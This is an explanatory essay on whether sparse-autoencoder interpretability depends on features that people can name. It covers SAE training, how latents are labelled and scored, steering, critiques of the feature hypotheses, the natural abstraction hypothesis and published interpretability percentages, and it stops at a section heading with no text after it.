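# Does Sparse-Autoencoder Interpretability Depend on Human-Nameable Features?

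## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how do its features get names?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long learned list. Researchers hope the features will be easier to understand than the raw activity, and they give many of them short descriptions, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into components.

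The approach took its present shape in two papers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried it on a very weak, single-layer language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. Cunningham and colleagues independently developed much the same method in 2023. The researchers wanted each item on the list to be "monosemantic", or to have a single meaning.

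An SAE's training makes no reference to human concepts, though readers can easily get the idea that it searches for them, because both papers show many features with clear descriptions. People or another language model write those descriptions after training, so one can ask how much of the method would still work if the features couldn't be described.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The list has 512 numbers in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, and thousands in larger models. In the kind of layer they studied, each number is the output of one neuron.

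Reading an activation neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues point to a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals very little about what the model is doing.

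The main proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more variables than it has neurons by giving each variable its own direction in activation space, meaning its own combination of neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but for a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, but this does little harm as long as few of the variables are active at once. Few are active at once in text, since most passages contain no Arabic script, DNA sequence or HTTP request. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the same group, showed that small networks can learn this arrangement during training when the useful variables are sparse in the data. Superposition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent some features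 (the weaker form) or all features (the stronger form) as directions.

Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still mixed meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Suppose a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has three tokens to choose from, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has two tokens to choose from, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because mixing meanings gives better predictions, the researchers left the model as it was and looked for the directions after training.

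People use "feature" both for the units that an SAE learns and for whatever the model itself represents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call the SAE's units latents, which helps to keep the two apart. A model feature is a variable that the model itself represents and uses, and a given latent may or may not capture one. Concepts are distinct from both. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and in practice they identify it by a natural-language description. Whether latents, model features and concepts correspond is an empirical question, so we should not define the terms in a way that assumes they do.

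### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, where $m$ (the width of the SAE) is usually much larger than $d$. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the encoder turns the activation into a code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers of which nearly all are zero:

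$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then turns the code back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. When latent $i$ is active, it adds the direction $d_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction, scaled by $z_i$. The dictionary is the set of all $m$ directions.

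Training adjusts the learned quantities, over millions or billions of activations, so as to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate. The sparsity term $S$ penalizes codes with much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both Anthropic papers use an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the entries of $z$. On its own, halving every latent's activity and doubling the length of its direction would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each latent's activity by the length of its direction in the penalty.

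Researchers then describe a finished SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, or one minus the squared error divided by the error that would result from always guessing the average activation. The two pull against each other, since at a fixed width a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each of them fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. (Many of the latents did nothing: 65% of those in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.)

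The main types of SAE differ in $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to keep the rest few.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues scaled up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets all others to zero, so that L0 equals $k$ and the loss needs no sparsity term.
- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

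The two later types address a defect of the L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of activations as well as their number and so pushes every active latent toward zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that in a ReLU SAE, a latent's input is often slightly positive even when the thing it responds to is absent. Lowering the offset removes these false activations but also makes every genuine activation too small, whereas a threshold removes them without changing the genuine values. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes a further variant that fixes the total number of active latents for a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than others.

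In every version, the encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a cutoff, all in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes before choosing this weaker one, partly because of scale. They also worried that a very strong algorithm might recover structure from the activations that the model can't use, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the model's own layers. This second reason concerns which variables the model can use, regardless of whether a person could interpret them.

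### One activation, two codes

A case in two dimensions shows what the loss settles and what it leaves open. Suppose that an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one, and no offsets. The activation is (2.5, 2.4). One possible code is (0.5, 0, 3), which gives

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 3\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.5+1.8,\; 2.4) = (2.3,\,2.4).$$

Another code, (2.3, 2.4, 0), also gives (2.3, 2.4) without using the slanted direction. The table also includes a code that uses only the slanted direction.

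| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents | L1 penalty (before $\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 3) | (2.3, 2.4) | 0.04 | 2 | 3.5 |
| (2.3, 2.4, 0) | (2.3, 2.4) | 0.04 | 2 | 4.7 |
| (0, 0, 3.42) | (2.05, 2.74) | 0.31 | 1 | 3.42 |

The single-latent code is sparser, but its error is about eight times as large. The codes (0.5, 0, 3) and (2.3, 2.4, 0) have the same error and the same number of active latents, so the loss of a TopK SAE is equal for both, and so is that of a JumpReLU SAE. Only an L1 penalty distinguishes them, at 3.5 for the first and 4.7 for the second. Adding 0.2 to the first entry of each code makes both reconstructions exact and raises the L1 penalties to 3.7 and 4.9, but the TopK and JumpReLU losses are still the same for both codes.

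Suppose someone labels the three latents "France", "cooking" and "French cooking". Under the code (0.5, 0, 3), the passage is about French cooking, with a little extra France. Under the code (2.3, 2.4, 0), it is about France and about cooking, and French cooking as such does not appear. These are different accounts of what the model is representing, and they fit the activation equally well. The L1 penalty favors the code whose numbers have the smaller sum, but a smaller sum has no obvious bearing on which of the three variables the model's later layers use.

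Real training is less permissive than this, because one dictionary has to reconstruct an enormous number of activations. But the loss still measures only error and sparsity, and even a perfect score on both guarantees little. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with a separate direction for every possible activation. It needs only one active latent per token and makes no error. Such an SAE would list everything the model could compute without analyzing any of it, and they call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

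### From a latent to a label

An SAE's training loss doesn't use words or labels. Training takes in activations and produces directions, and deleting every label afterwards wouldn't change how well the SAE reconstructs those activations. Peng and colleagues contrast this with concept bottleneck models, an older design in which people choose the concepts before training. Human judgement does have some influence on an SAE through the choice of settings. Bricken and colleagues looked through the latents of many training runs and asked whether they seemed interpretable, and Templeton and colleagues trusted low loss as a guide partly because dictionaries with low loss tended to yield interpretable latents. But these judgements are about the dictionary as a whole and don't specify which concepts the SAE should find.

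To name a latent, researchers first run the model over a large body of text, record the latent's activity on every token, and pull out passages where it fires. The choice of passages matters, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if researchers read only the twenty passages on which it fires hardest. For this reason, Bricken and colleagues divided the range of each latent's activity into eleven equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent is active. That share is only 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active.

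Someone then has to say what the passages have in common. When a person does this, it looks like hypothesis testing. Templeton and colleagues noticed a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar mistakes in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. It did not fire on a misspelling in English prose, which suggested that it was not a latent for typing errors in general. It also fired on a division by zero and on an invalid input to a function, neither of which involves a misspelling. They described the latent as responding to "a broad variety of errors in code", but added that they had not shown it to cover all of them.

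People can't label millions of latents by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of tokens on which a latent was active and asked for an explanation. In the basic procedure Peng and colleagues describe, the model receives passages with high latent activity alongside passages with low activity and has to state what only the high-activity passages have in common.

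A label written this way is a guess, and the next step is to score it. Bricken and colleagues followed a method that Bills and colleagues had proposed for neurons in 2023. They gave Claude the label and some new text, but not the latent's real activity, and asked it to predict how active the latent would be on each token. They did this for 60 snippets of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per latent, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and real activity, a kind of measure called an automated interpretability score. Templeton and colleagues added a simpler test for selected latents, in which Claude 3 Opus read about a thousand activations of a latent and rated each from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent).

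Labels that are too broad can get high scores under both methods. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" fits every passage on which the unit fires, so it scores highly under the method of Bills and colleagues, even though it wrongly predicts that the unit will fire on many other passages. The 0-to-3 rating has the same problem because the rater sees only text on which the latent fired. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its supposed concept is present, and that many latents may represent something narrower than their labels. A high score therefore means that the label roughly describes where the latent fires, but the label may still omit much of what makes the latent specific.

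The description does not have to be a sentence. Testing whether English labels were too broad took too much computation, so Gao and colleagues used a less demanding program, Neuron to Graph, which describes a latent by short token patterns with wildcards. Such a pattern can predict when a latent fires without naming any concept. Scoring strictly requires only something that predicts activity, and an English phrase is one of several options.

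Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels produced in this way depend only on a latent's activations, not on its influence on the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test that influence by steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's value while the model is running, letting the later layers continue from the altered activation, and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a program that had no error. With the same latent at a large negative value and a faulty program, it gave the output that the program would have produced without the fault. Setting a latent for addition to five times its maximum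 led the model to report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

These results carry weight because nothing in the procedure forced the labels to match the latents' effects. The training loss never involves the model's output, and the labels came only from observing where each latent fires. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was also inactive in the conversation until the researchers raised its activation. Bricken and colleagues ran a related check on a larger scale by asking Claude to use each label to pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

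However, steering at ten times the maximum puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces. Removing a latent is a gentler test. When Bricken and colleagues also tried setting the Arabic latent to zero throughout a passage, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Ronge and colleagues repeated the main steps with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They reproduced the basic extraction and steering of latents, but found that the effects of steering varied with the layer, the strength of the intervention and the surrounding text.

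## Which steps assume that features match human concepts?

When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the direction, the label and the effect on the model all agreed. It is tempting to generalize from such cases and picture the whole model as a long list of directions, each with a name. That picture combines four claims:

1. Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list.
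2. Each direction has one meaning.
3. A person can put that meaning into words by looking at the latent in isolation, meaning at the text on which it fires and the output it promotes.
4. A large enough catalogue of directions and meanings describes the whole model.

People often conflate these claims, although evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. A model might add up directions, as the first claim requires, but use many of them for internal bookkeeping that means nothing to a person. Or it might represent only things that people can easily describe, but in a format more complicated than directions. Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, insists on separating the claims in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thinks that much work on SAEs relies on the later claims without stating them.

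### What each step needs

| Step | Sparse sums of directions | One meaning each | Statable in isolation | Complete catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an SAE | Only if the latents are to reflect the model's own variables | No | No | No |
| Labelling a latent | No | For that latent | For that latent | No |
| Ranking dictionaries by their share of interpretable latents | Yes | For nearly all latents | For nearly all latents | No |
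| Steering with a latent | Only that this direction affects the output | No | Only to choose the latent by its label | No |
| Declaring a model safe because the catalogue lists nothing dangerous | For everything relevant to safety | For everything relevant to safety | For everything relevant to safety | Yes |

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require any of the four claims to be true. The optimizer will lower the loss and return a dictionary for any collection of numbers, including random ones. If the model doesn't build its activations from a few directions at a time, the dictionary compresses the activations, but we can learn little from it about which variables the model uses.

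Labelling assumes more, but only about one latent at a time, and a bad score can show that the assumption was wrong. If only a thousand latents out of a million had accurate labels, the failures elsewhere wouldn't make those thousand labels less accurate.

Researchers assume that nearly everything in a model has a meaning people can state when they use the share of interpretable latents to judge how faithful a dictionary is. Using the share only to report how much of a dictionary people can read doesn't require this assumption. Suppose a layer has 100 variables, and 60 of them have short descriptions in human terms. Dictionary A has one latent for each variable, so 60% of its latents are interpretable. Dictionary B also has 100 latents, but it misses 30 of the variables that lack such descriptions and uses those latents for narrower versions of the describable ones, so 90% of its latents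 are interpretable. Reconstruction error might reveal what B has lost, but the loss is also why B has the higher share. Smith also complains that evaluating dictionaries by this share relies on far more than the linear representation hypothesis.

Steering does not require labels. One could raise each latent's activation in turn, record how the output changes, and use the latents that have useful effects. A label lets one skip this search by suggesting which latent to try.

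In safety work, a single well-understood latent for deception could help someone find it, even if most of the dictionary were unreadable. But ruling deception out by reading the dictionary, the hope called enumerative safety, requires all four claims.

### Assumptions about shape

SAE designs do make other assumptions, about how the things a model represents are arranged in activation space. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces these assumptions to the encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a group of activations only if a flat boundary separates that group from all the others, a property called linear separability.

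This can fail even in one dimension. Suppose three groups of activations are at −1, 0 and 1, and a latent fires when $wx + b$ is above some threshold $t$. To fire on the middle group alone, the latent needs $b > t$, $w + b \le t$ and $-w + b \le t$. Adding the last two conditions gives $b \le t$, which contradicts the first, so no such latent exists.

A TopK SAE keeps only the latents with the largest inputs for each token. Each latent is therefore active in a wedge-shaped region, and a group of activations needs its own range of angles to get its own latents. If we ignore offsets, doubling an activation doubles the input to every latent and leaves their ranking unchanged, so two groups that differ only in their distance from the origin will activate the same latents. TopK also gives every token the same number of latents, although some groups spread over many more dimensions than others.

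Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did poorly at picking out a cluster that wasn't linearly separable, and TopK had high reconstruction error on clusters with more dimensions than its fixed number of active latents. Their own design, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points, and it handled both kinds of cluster. The older designs showed the same limitations on a small language model trained on formal languages and on an image model.

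These clusters were random points that stood for nothing, so the failures can't be due to a lack of human meaning. A familiar concept can also have an awkward shape. Hindupur and colleagues mention weekdays, which recur in a cycle. The full paper, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), therefore treats choosing an SAE as matching the encoder to the shape of the data. One can work out which shapes an existing encoder suits, or design an encoder for data whose shape is known.

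A concept's shape in activation space can still make it harder to label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that occupy a curved surface. A standard SAE can capture one with a group of directions that together span the surface, whereas other methods place landmark points along it. When several latents cover one concept, someone who labels them separately may describe fragments of the concept without recognizing that they belong together.

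### Smith's case against the stronger claims

Smith accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent some features as directions, and called it well supported. When readers questioned this, he explained that he meant only that researchers can often find an uncontroversial example of a direction that stands for something, and he granted that his original wording went further. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) similarly states that high-level concepts often behave roughly like directions, but that real networks rarely reach the perfect arrangement that simple theories predict.

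He doubts the strong form, which holds that directions account for everything. He also doubts what he calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction represents something people can interpret on its own.

Part of the difficulty is saying what counts as "one meaning". A latent for dogs might have one meaning or as many as there are breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a simpler concept than "dog" or just a narrower one. Still, an Arabic-script latent is obviously closer to having one meaning than a neuron that responds to citations, HTTP requests and Korean, as Smith grants. Such comparisons are enough to justify preferring latents to neurons, but not to determine when a dictionary has reached the right level of detail.

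Smith's best-known example is the counter in a program's loop. A program may count how many times it has repeated a step, and that count can be very important inside the program without matching anything noticeable in its input or output. For example, a model might take a number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this until it reaches 1. One of the model's latents might fire when this takes exactly seven steps, which is true of 3, 20, 21 and 128. Someone who saw only passages containing those numbers would not know how to label the latent.

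But "took seven steps" is an ordinary human idea, and anyone who knew the procedure could supply the label. So the example is a stronger objection to interpreting latents in isolation than to describing them in words. Language models also may not contain such counters, since they compute each token in a fixed number of layers. Smith anticipates this objection and replies that internal variables of this kind could be ruled out only if the computation were fundamentally shallow, which he considers a very strong claim. However, he gives no example of an actual counter. The closest thing he mentions is a latent for the nth item in a list, which he thinks researchers have observed, but that latent tracks something in the text.

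Smith found a more concrete problem while studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses. Several latents appeared to represent whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the same latents across a whole dataset, many of them had a more specific role in the passages that activated them most strongly. He concludes, echoing Wittgenstein, that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may vary from one computation to another.

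A defender could say that the specific description was right. A latent for one kind of plural noun also carries the information that the noun is plural, and the relative-clause computation may need only that information. On this view, each latent still has one meaning. But a person who knew only the specific label could still fail to see what the latent was doing in the sentence, so they would also need a description of the computation.

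The argument with the widest consequences comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves appropriately without such a part. Dennett argued that not all representation can be explicit. A chess player may picture the board, but must then find a legal move on the imagined board, which is much the same problem as finding one on the real board.

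A network could follow the rule for knights by connecting each of the 64 squares to the squares a knight can reach from it, such as b1 to a3, c3 and d2. An SAE might then find latents for the squares, but there would be no latent for the rule. Smith's own example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favored it. The program may not represent the reasons for that choice anywhere.

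AlphaZero is a somewhat convenient example because its search is a separate procedure that calls the network repeatedly. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. He also accepts that the decision itself must appear somewhere, although one can usually observe it anyway. The network with the 64 squares doesn't depend on any search. One could list everything its activations represent and still not know how knights move, because that knowledge is in the connections.

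This assumption matters for estimates of how many features remain to be found. Templeton and colleagues believed that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Smith thinks a key reason for such estimates is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. Such recall is a good reason to expect more latents only if a model needs a dedicated direction for each fact it can recall. Ronge and colleagues add that Templeton and colleagues never specify what a complete set would be.

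One reader of the essay doubted that current methods could show whether researchers can't name some latents because the model doesn't work entirely in directions, or because it does but the directions are unfamiliar. Smith replied that the right evidence would be a mechanism that clearly does a job but that directions describe badly. He pointed to a paper that had found representations needing more than one dimension. A large number of unlabelled latents alone therefore doesn't show which claim has failed.

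In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and put "is wrong" in the title. He now thinks that a regress was always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a latent for it, we still have to explain how the latent understands the concept. I think a defender can reasonably answer that the latent is about Arabic because of what makes it fire and what the later layers do with it, and that no further understanding is necessary. But this answer makes the latent's meaning depend on the surrounding computation, which is most of what Smith wanted to show.

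He does not conclude that SAEs are useless, and working on them was a fairly large part of his job when he wrote the essay. He thought they probably depended only on the weak linear hypothesis and superposition, and later described them as a tool for exploring and debugging models rather than for finding the model's true variables. He sees more merit in a version in which directions are the model's main internal format and people stay agnostic about what they mean, though he is still skeptical of it.

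### Freiesleben's two conditions

Claiming that a latent matches a concept requires a test. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives two conditions for a part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active on instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

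Ronge and colleagues adapt these conditions to SAEs as a working hypothesis. In their version, a latent is human-interpretable only if both it fires reliably in response to a human concept in the input and manipulating it changes the same concept in the output.

The usual labelling procedure doesn't quite test for coactivation, because it starts from passages on which the latent fires. If a latent fired on only one in ten passages about dogs, and on nothing else, the label "dogs" would seem right, but the latent would fail Freiesleben's condition. For functional role, removing a latent is a better test than raising its activation, because the question is whether the model normally relies on it.

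Neither of Freiesleben's conditions mentions people. He defines a human concept separately, as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. So a latent could in principle satisfy both conditions for a concept that no human has. But nobody could confirm this in the ordinary way, because testing for coactivation requires someone to pick out instances of the concept. Freiesleben notices the same limitation in an older technique called TCAV, which finds the direction for a concept from examples that people supply. An SAE can find a direction without such examples, but researchers still need them to check what the direction represents.

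The set of human concepts also changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. If a researcher learned to recognize the pattern an unfamiliar latent responds to and managed to explain it to a colleague, that pattern would become a human concept by Freiesleben's definition.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main reason to expect features to match human concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the independent AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. According to *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the forum LessWrong, it starts from the observation that most of the detail in a physical system is irrelevant to anything far away, and that the relevant information fits into a much smaller summary. The hypothesis is that human concepts are typically these summaries, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately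 the same ones.

If this is right, a good dictionary should contain mostly features that people already have words for. Ronge and colleagues contrast this with the view of Bereska and Gavves, who reviewed the field in 2024. Bereska and Gavves see no principled reason for a model's features to be interpretable, and think they may become less so as models grow.

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical summary of Wentworth's work, separates the empirical hypothesis from the mathematics intended to describe it. The mathematics has since developed into a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are certain to translate into another's. (Their "latents" are hidden variables in a probabilistic model, and have nothing to do with the units of an SAE.) Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$.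 Each explains the connection between the two with a hidden variable $\Lambda$, and the explanation must be full, in the sense that the observations are independent given the variable:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Alice's variable $\Lambda^A$ is natural if, in addition, either observation alone is enough to determine it. Writing $H$ for the uncertainty that remains, this means

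$$H(\Lambda^A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda^A \mid X_2) = 0.$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural. Given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated regions are independent, and you can work out the temperature from either region.

The theorem is that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob's variable determines it, whatever Bob's variable is. This is because both observations contain Alice's variable, and everything they share must pass through Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition guarantees a translation. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her variable follows from each of them separately. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

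Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is a language model. If Alice's concept is natural and the other conditions hold, Bob's variables determine it. This helps anyone looking for a particular concept, though the translation may involve many of the model's variables at once and need not correspond to a single direction. Naming every latent requires the opposite translation, from the person's concepts to the model's variables. The theorem provides that only where the model's variables are also natural, which they may well not be. For example, if Bob uses $X_1$, his variable includes every detail of one region of the gas, and Alice can't recover it from the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both agents make the same predictions, but a model that predicts better than people presumably uses something that they miss.

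I think the most serious objection to the hypothesis is that training a model to predict rewards any reliable pattern, even one that isn't natural or that people don't use. Freiesleben discusses evidence for this from image classifiers. Noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers also learn patterns that are reliable in ordinary images but that people don't rely on, such as the fine texture typical of sweaters. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that humans don't use than ones they do. However, he was writing mainly about classifiers, and he thinks models that generate data are more promising for finding concepts.

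Wentworth and Lorell can point to a good deal of agreement in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain a lot of structure that people recognize, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks successfully. But most of these networks learned from text and pictures that people made. A model predicts human writing better if it represents the concepts people write with, even if those concepts aren't natural in Wentworth's sense. So we have a decent case for expecting many familiar features in a language model without assuming the hypothesis. The case is weaker for whatever a model learns by trial and error, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself.

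## How many learned features can be put into words?

If language models learn many of the concepts that people use in writing, most latents should be easy to describe. Researchers have been checking this since 2023, and they can usually find at least some pattern in a latent picked at random. But their results can't be combined into a single percentage, because each study uses a different definition of "interpretable".

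### The published figures

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automated score, so one of them rated latents and neurons blind. He scored each on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the text on which the unit fired and the tokens it promoted. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't guess what it represented. The team had already excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents (11%) because they never or almost never fired.

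By 2024, researchers were mostly using human ratings to compare SAE designs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had raters answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each latent was interpretable, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same three answers in another study. Both studies found the newer designs about as interpretable as the older ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had crowdworkers rate latents' interpretability from 0 to 100. Random latents scored 52.8, while latents already identified as important for two tasks scored 62.3 and 81.5.

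Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested interpretability without using labels. They looked at five short passages, four of which activated a latent, and tried to pick the one that didn't. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, on 56 latents from a small language model. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

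In 2026, language models do much of the judging. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used GPT-4o to describe and score each latent. *C²R* (2026) used one model to label 128 latents per SAE from 15 passages each, then had GPT-5-mini use the labels to predict activity on 15 new passages. GPT-5-mini agreed with people 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their judgements was only 0.74. Agreement can be that high when most cases are easy, so the correlation is probably more informative about the difficult ones.

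| Study | Who judged | Which latents | Did weak activations count? | What passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | 412 activity ranges from 162 latents and neurons | Yes | A rubric score above 8 |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | Groups of 5 and 7 raters | 342 random latents | Raters focused on the strongest | "Yes" to having an explanation |
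| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 5 raters | 405 latents from 81 SAEs | Yes | "Yes" to "mostly monosemantic" |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Crowdworkers | Random latents and latents important for a task | Raters saw the strongest first | No cutoff, only a rating |
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | 56 latents from four layers | Yes | No cutoff, only accuracy |
| *ScopeSAE* | GPT-4o | 100 latents per method, after filtering | No | No cutoff, only an average score |

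### Why the percentages are not comparable

The choice of cutoff alone can reverse the conclusion. A third of Paulo and Belrose's latents are interpretable if the cutoff is 80% accuracy, but six in seven are if it is 30%. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. In that test, 61 of 141 latents (43%) beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. The paper's own cutoff of 50% accuracy is stricter, so at most 43% of the latents pass.

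Scoring formulas also differ. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores a label by the harmonic mean of the share of active passages it fits and the share of inactive passages it rules out. A label so vague that it fits every passage scores 0 on this measure, although its plain accuracy would be 50% on an even mix of active and inactive passages.

Researchers also draw their samples from different pools. The ScopeSAE sample came from latents that had passed filters for activity and number of contexts. The paper calls these latents "interpretable features" before GPT-4o has scored any of them. The Boltz-1 sample excluded the latents that fire most often because hardly any of them were clearly interpretable.

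Including weak activations generally lowers the figures. Paulo and Belrose reported 78% accuracy on the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly gives a rough estimate, read from a graph, that fewer than 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge latent's activations have anything to do with the bridge.

Most studies also count every latent equally, however much the SAE uses it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's share of the total activity on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of that activity. Ten latents are 0.06% of a dictionary of 16,384, so the percentage of latents rated interpretable hardly changes if nobody can interpret those ten. Zhang and Wang found that the latents contributing the most activity were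 systematically harder to interpret, so an unweighted percentage overstates how much of the SAE's activity can be interpreted.

They also point out that random sampling can hide errors in the labels of rare latents. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test passages may contain neither. The label "Socrates" would then correctly predict that the latent does not fire on any of them, and nobody would notice that the label omits Los Angeles. Scoring involves many choices of this kind, so it is unsurprising that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated scores to the scoring pipeline.

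### Several meanings, or a role in the output

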